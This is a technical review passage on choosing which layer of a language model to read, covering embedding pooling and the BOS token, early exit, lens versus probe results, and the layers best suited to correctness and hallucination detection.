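In both sets of results, the last layer is seldom the best. The results for the middle layers may also differ less than the summaries suggest. If scores peak at 35% of depth, dip, and peak again at 90% at almost the same height, small differences in method could change which peak is higher and move the "best layer" across half the network.

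One such difference is pooling, the step that turns a text's token vectors into a single vector. According to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025), the most common method for decoder-only models is last-token pooling, which keeps only the final token's vector. Under the causal mask, only that vector can draw on the whole text. Mean pooling averages all the token vectors, including those computed without access to later tokens.

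Last-token pooling relies on a single token's vector to represent the whole text. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) found that last-token embeddings get sharply worse as texts get longer, while mean pooling remains more stable. Rizwan and colleagues also got better results from mean pooling on statements of fact, though the two methods often performed similarly on image captions. For the MTEB tasks, they used mean pooling with the ordinary models and last-token pooling with the embedding models. Neither Skean and colleagues nor Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues state which method they used, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to pooling.

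With mean pooling, it also matters whether the average includes the BOS token. Suppose the BOS vector has a length of 1,000, and each content token adds 10 in a direction that represents the text's subject, at right angles to BOS. A ten-token query and a 100-token document share a subject. Another ten-token text is about something unrelated. Averaging and adding give vectors that point the same way, so the sums are enough to compare them:

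| Text | BOS direction | Subject A | Subject B | Cosine with query | Cosine without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Long document, same subject | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Short text, other subject | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0.99 | 0 |

With BOS in the average, the unrelated text looks like the better match because it is the same length as the query. Leaving BOS out reverses the order. A BOS vector with a large norm can therefore push all similarities close to 1 and also change the ranking, particularly in retrieval, where queries are usually much shorter than documents. In the motorcycle example, it would favour the distractor, which has as many words as the anchor, over the paraphrase, which is two words shorter.

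Rizwan and colleagues' formula averages over every token position, and they don't mention excluding the BOS token. If they included it, the dip and the low entropy could partly have the same cause. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Gemma 3 has massive activations with or without a BOS token, but much larger ones with it.

BOS can't easily explain the whole dip, though. Massive activations usually appear within the first 20% of depth, while these scores kept improving until nearly halfway. Scores for last-token embeddings, which don't include the BOS vector, also stagnated in the middle layers. The best evidence comes from Rizwan and colleagues, who avoided pooling by training probes on individual token vectors to identify which sense of a word a text uses. In Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell at intermediate depths and partly recovered later, so this model does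 seem to lose some accessible meaning in its middle layers.

Deleting BOS from the input, unlike leaving it out of the average, can badly damage a model. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), a model trained with BOS always in first place had a loss of 2.69. Removing BOS at test time raised the loss to 7.56 and nearly eliminated the attention sink.

### Tasks, models and training

The studies also used different tasks, which could make a dip shallower but couldn't hide it. Skean and colleagues' 32 tasks include six for clustering and four for reranking, the two types in which Rizwan and colleagues saw no dip. Clustering scores rose unevenly with depth, and reranking scores hardly changed. The other 22 are various classification and similarity tasks. If those dipped by 3 points and the other ten didn't dip, the average would fall by 2.1 points.

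Skean and colleagues' list omits retrieval, which may depend more on the upper layers. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) builds text vectors from the value vectors inside the attention heads instead of from the residual stream. The model computes values after normalisation, so a BOS vector can't dominate them merely by having a large norm. The table gives scores for Llama 2 with values from different parts of the network, on three task types with three datasets each.

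| Layers used | Retrieval | Clustering | Similarity | All 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | 21.6 | 19.8 | 63.8 | 42.4 |
| Lowest 50% | 22.0 | 22.4 | 62.2 | 42.4 |
| All | 38.3 | 28.8 | 65.6 | 50.1 |

Adding the upper half of the network improved retrieval by 16 points and similarity by 3. This suggests that results from similarity tasks are a poor basis for choosing a layer for retrieval. Each row combines many layers, so the comparison doesn't identify the best single layer.

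Differences between models are harder to rule out, because the two sides tested no model in common. The most closely related models are Llama 3 8B, for which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report a middle peak, and Llama 3.2, for which Rizwan and colleagues report a dip. If model family fully explained the disagreement, these two should show more similar patterns.

Training a model for embeddings moves the best layer upwards. In Rizwan and colleagues' two embedding models, scores were flat or rose slowly through the middle layers and then increased sharply. Such training usually optimizes the last layer's output vector, so the late layers learn to produce a good embedding instead of a next-token prediction. This would also explain why LLM2Vec gained so little from switching to an intermediate layer.

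A prompt can have a similar effect without any training. PromptEOL prompts the model to express a sentence's meaning in one word, and uses the vector from which the model would predict that word as the sentence's embedding. *ReverseEOL* (2026) tested this method and a variant on similarity tasks with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B. The last layer was never the best choice, while the second-to-last was the best or very close to it. The prompt turns the embedding task into a prediction task, so it makes sense that the layers that form the prediction are the useful ones.

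To settle the dispute about the middle layers, someone would need to test the same models with both pooling methods, with and without the BOS token in the average, and report the results for each type of task separately.

### Generation and early exit

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured next-token prediction at every layer by applying the logit lens on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity was above 10,000 in the early layers and fell steadily to between 10 and 25 at full depth. A perplexity of 10,000 is as bad as guessing evenly among 10,000 tokens. In several models, the sharpest improvement came in the last 15% of layers.

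Multiple-choice questions gave a similar result. The tests were ARC Easy and ARC Challenge (school science questions), HellaSwag (sentence completion) and WinoGrande (working out what pronouns refer to). In the larger models, accuracy changed little over the first 40% to 60% of the layers and then rose sharply. Giving the models five solved examples raised the final accuracy but didn't change the shape of the curve.

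These results are relevant to early exit, which saves computation by stopping at an intermediate layer and using its prediction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest choosing the exit layer to suit the task. This is simple for embeddings, because the layers above the chosen one don't need to run. Taking the vectors from layer 20 of a 32-layer model skips 37.5% of the layers.

Text generation leaves less room for skipping later layers. Stopping halfway for every token would ruin most predictions, so a practical method has to stop early on easy tokens and run every layer for harder ones. Predictions of words such as "the" tend to settle in earlier layers than others, which average perplexity doesn't show. But the savings are modest even when many tokens can stop early. If half of all tokens stopped after layer 24 of a 32-layer model, the model would skip only 12.5% of its layer computations.

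An exit rule also has to detect when a prediction is ready. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the entropy of the predicted distribution, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is, fell fastest towards the end of the network. A rule that requires high confidence would therefore rarely stop a token early. A token that exits at layer 24 also has no keys or values in the layers above, where later tokens may need to attend to it. The system then has to compute the missing vectors or find a substitute.

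*The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) found that recent models are less suited to early exit than Llama 2 7B, because fewer of their layers are redundant. The paper suggests that better training methods and newer architectures have shifted computation towards the later layers. Savings measured on older models may therefore not carry over to newer ones.

### Why a lens understates what a layer contains

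On ARC Easy, linear probes did best on layers 25% to 75% of the way through the models, but the logit lens showed little improvement until about halfway. Both tests used the same models and questions, so a layer can contain information about an answer well before the lens can decode it.

Suppose a layer marks the correct one of four answers by adding a vector in direction u, and a later layer converts that signal into a higher score for the answer's first word. If the unembedding vectors of all four first words are perpendicular to u, the signal has no effect on their lens scores, but a probe that has learned to detect u can still be right every time.

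The tuned lens didn't solve this problem. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tried it on Pythia 410M, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and the curves looked much the same. A tuned lens learns one map for all kinds of text. If science questions are rare in its training data, the direction that marks their answers contributes little to the loss, so the lens is unlikely to learn to translate it.

Probes can also rely on features that the model itself doesn't use, so probes and the lens are useful for different decisions. Someone who wants to stop the model early and print its next word needs the lens result. Someone training a classifier on a layer should test the classifier itself instead of using the lens.

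### Finding out whether an answer is correct

A classifier of this kind can check a model's answers. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used an especially simple one. They ran 50 questions through a model with their correct and incorrect answers, and took the vector of the last token at one layer, scaled to length 1. Then

direction = average over questions of [h(correct answer) − mean of h(wrong answers)]

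score of a new answer = direction · h(new answer)

and the answer with the highest score wins. On ARC Challenge, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose correctly 61.1% of the time by this method, compared with 41.0% when the researchers picked the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. For Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 66.5% and 44.4%.

In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the best layer on validation data was between 56% and 70% of the way up. Armstrong and colleagues call this depth universal, but they tried only seven settings, from 60% to 90% of depth, so they didn't test any layer in the first half. (The 56% figure comes from a 16-layer model, in which the 60% setting rounds down to layer 9.)

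*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) did search that half, training linear probes on six question sets with Llama 3.1 8B. The layer selected using validation data was always between layers 13 and 16 of 32, or about 40% to 50% of depth. Armstrong and colleagues had selected a layer at 65% of depth for the same model. Their method differs slightly from a probe, but the limit on their search is a likely reason for the gap.

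In the same study, researchers built a larger detector to compare parts of the network. One component always reads the change that every layer makes to the token vectors. Two others read the vectors themselves at selected layers. The researchers trained the detector on ARC Challenge and varied only which layers these two components read. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the detector picked the right answer, averaged over eight reasoning tests and four factual ones.

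| Layers read | Reasoning | Factual |
|---|---|---|
| Early third | 63.7 | 52.5 |
| Middle third | 75.6 | 61.3 |
| Late third | 69.5 | 57.3 |
| All 32 | 74.0 | 63.7 |

The component that covers the whole stack scored 63.1 on reasoning by itself. Reading the vectors in the early third raised that score by only 0.6 points, compared with 12.5 for the middle third and 6.4 for the late third. Each third contributed six layers, so the number of layers can't explain the difference. But these figures come from one model and one training set.

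Reading all the layers worked best on the factual tests, which the researchers attribute to useful information in the late layers. A single test, FACTOR-expert, accounts for 1.9 of the 2.4 points by which all the layers beat the middle third on average. Scores on that test were 72.0 with all the layers and 64.4 with the middle third. Linear probes trained directly on each factual test did best at layers 12 to 16, so the late layers don't seem to be the only ones that matter for facts.

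A detector may be unnecessary for some factual errors. Three of the four tests involve picking the true version of a passage in which someone has altered one fact. On all three, choosing the version to which the model gave the highest probability beat the detector. But on reasoning, this method averaged 55.1%, compared with 75.1% for the detector in the main comparison.

### No fixed depth for hallucinations

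The best layer for detecting hallucinations, in which a model presents something false as fact, varies between models and between studies of the same model. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that detection worked best at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, or 50% and 71% of depth. *DRIFT* (2026) also found a peak around layer 20 in Qwen2.5 7B, but *Detection Without Correction* (2026) put that model's peak at 85% of depth. In the latter study, the best depth ranged from 9% in the smallest GPT-2 to 59% in GPT-2 XL, while detection peaked at 25% in Pythia 6.9B, much earlier than in the smaller Pythia 1.4B.

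The best layer depends on the question set as well as the model. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3. At one of the two token positions it examined, the median best depth was 58% for trivia questions, 69% for school maths and 83% for medical questions. The paper finds that counting layers from the end gives a steadier rule than relative depth. At the same position, the best layer was 9 layers from the end in the 28-layer model and 11 from the end in the 36-layer and 64-layer models. However, the count still varied from 9 to 15 between question sets, and these results cover only one model family.

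Some published results also depend on which layers researchers tested. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that earlier studies often used a fixed middle layer or tested only a few candidates, such as layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and the last of 32. The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. A vector from the last token of the question is the same whichever answer the model samples, so it can't distinguish between right and wrong answers to that question.

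The exact choice of layer often matters little. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that good layers form a continuous band. For a Qwen model on one question set, layers 17 to 21 all had an AUROC above 0.93. Averaging the predictions of several good layers always raised the AUROC, but by less than 0.009.

Averaging the layers is also an option when there is no time to choose one. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used language models to encode text descriptions for an image-generating model. Averaging the vectors from all layers worked much better than using the last layer alone. Normalising each layer first worked better still, because it stops the layers with the longest vectors from dominating the average.

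### How to choose a layer

The table gives a starting point for each task. Where the evidence conflicts, it gives the range that a search should cover.

| Task | Best depth | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token | 100% | Strong |
| Multiple choice, answered by the model itself | 100%, with little gain before 40–60% | Strong, since both lenses agree |
| Classification and similarity | 25–75%, or the last few layers | Conflicting, though the very last layer is seldom best |
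| Clustering | Middle or later | Weak, because the curves are noisy |
| Retrieval | Upper half | Moderate, from few models |
| Similarity with a one-word prompt | Second-to-last layer | Moderate, from three models |
| Any embedding task, with a model trained for embeddings | Last few layers | Moderate, from few models |
| Judging answers to reasoning questions | 40–70% | Moderate, but the studies searched different ranges |
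| Detecting factual errors and hallucinations | Usually 50–85%, with some much earlier exceptions | Strong that the depth varies, weak for any one value |

Since no row gives a single reliable layer except at full depth, anyone who plans to use a model's internal vectors should test the layers on their own task:

1. Fix the pooling method, the prompt and the token positions before comparing layers. If more than one pooling method is a candidate, run the whole comparison for each, because the best layer may differ.
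2. Keep the BOS token in the input if the model had one in training, but leave its vector out of any average. In a model without a BOS token, check the norms for a massive activation, usually on the first token, and leave that token out instead.
3. Score every layer on validation data. A single pass through the model produces the vectors for all the layers, so a full search costs little more than a partial one.
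4. Prefer a layer in the middle of a good band to an isolated peak. With 200 validation questions and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 3.2 points, so a lead of 1 or 2 points may be luck. In Llama 3.2 1B, Armstrong and colleagues' validation data selected layer 9, which scored 44.7% on the test questions, while layer 12 would have scored 53.2%.
5. Test the chosen layer once on held-out data that played no part in the choice, and report the last layer's score beside it. The held-out texts should resemble those in the intended use, in length as well as subject. For detecting errors, they should also include the same kind of question. Armstrong and colleagues found that a direction learned from science questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.
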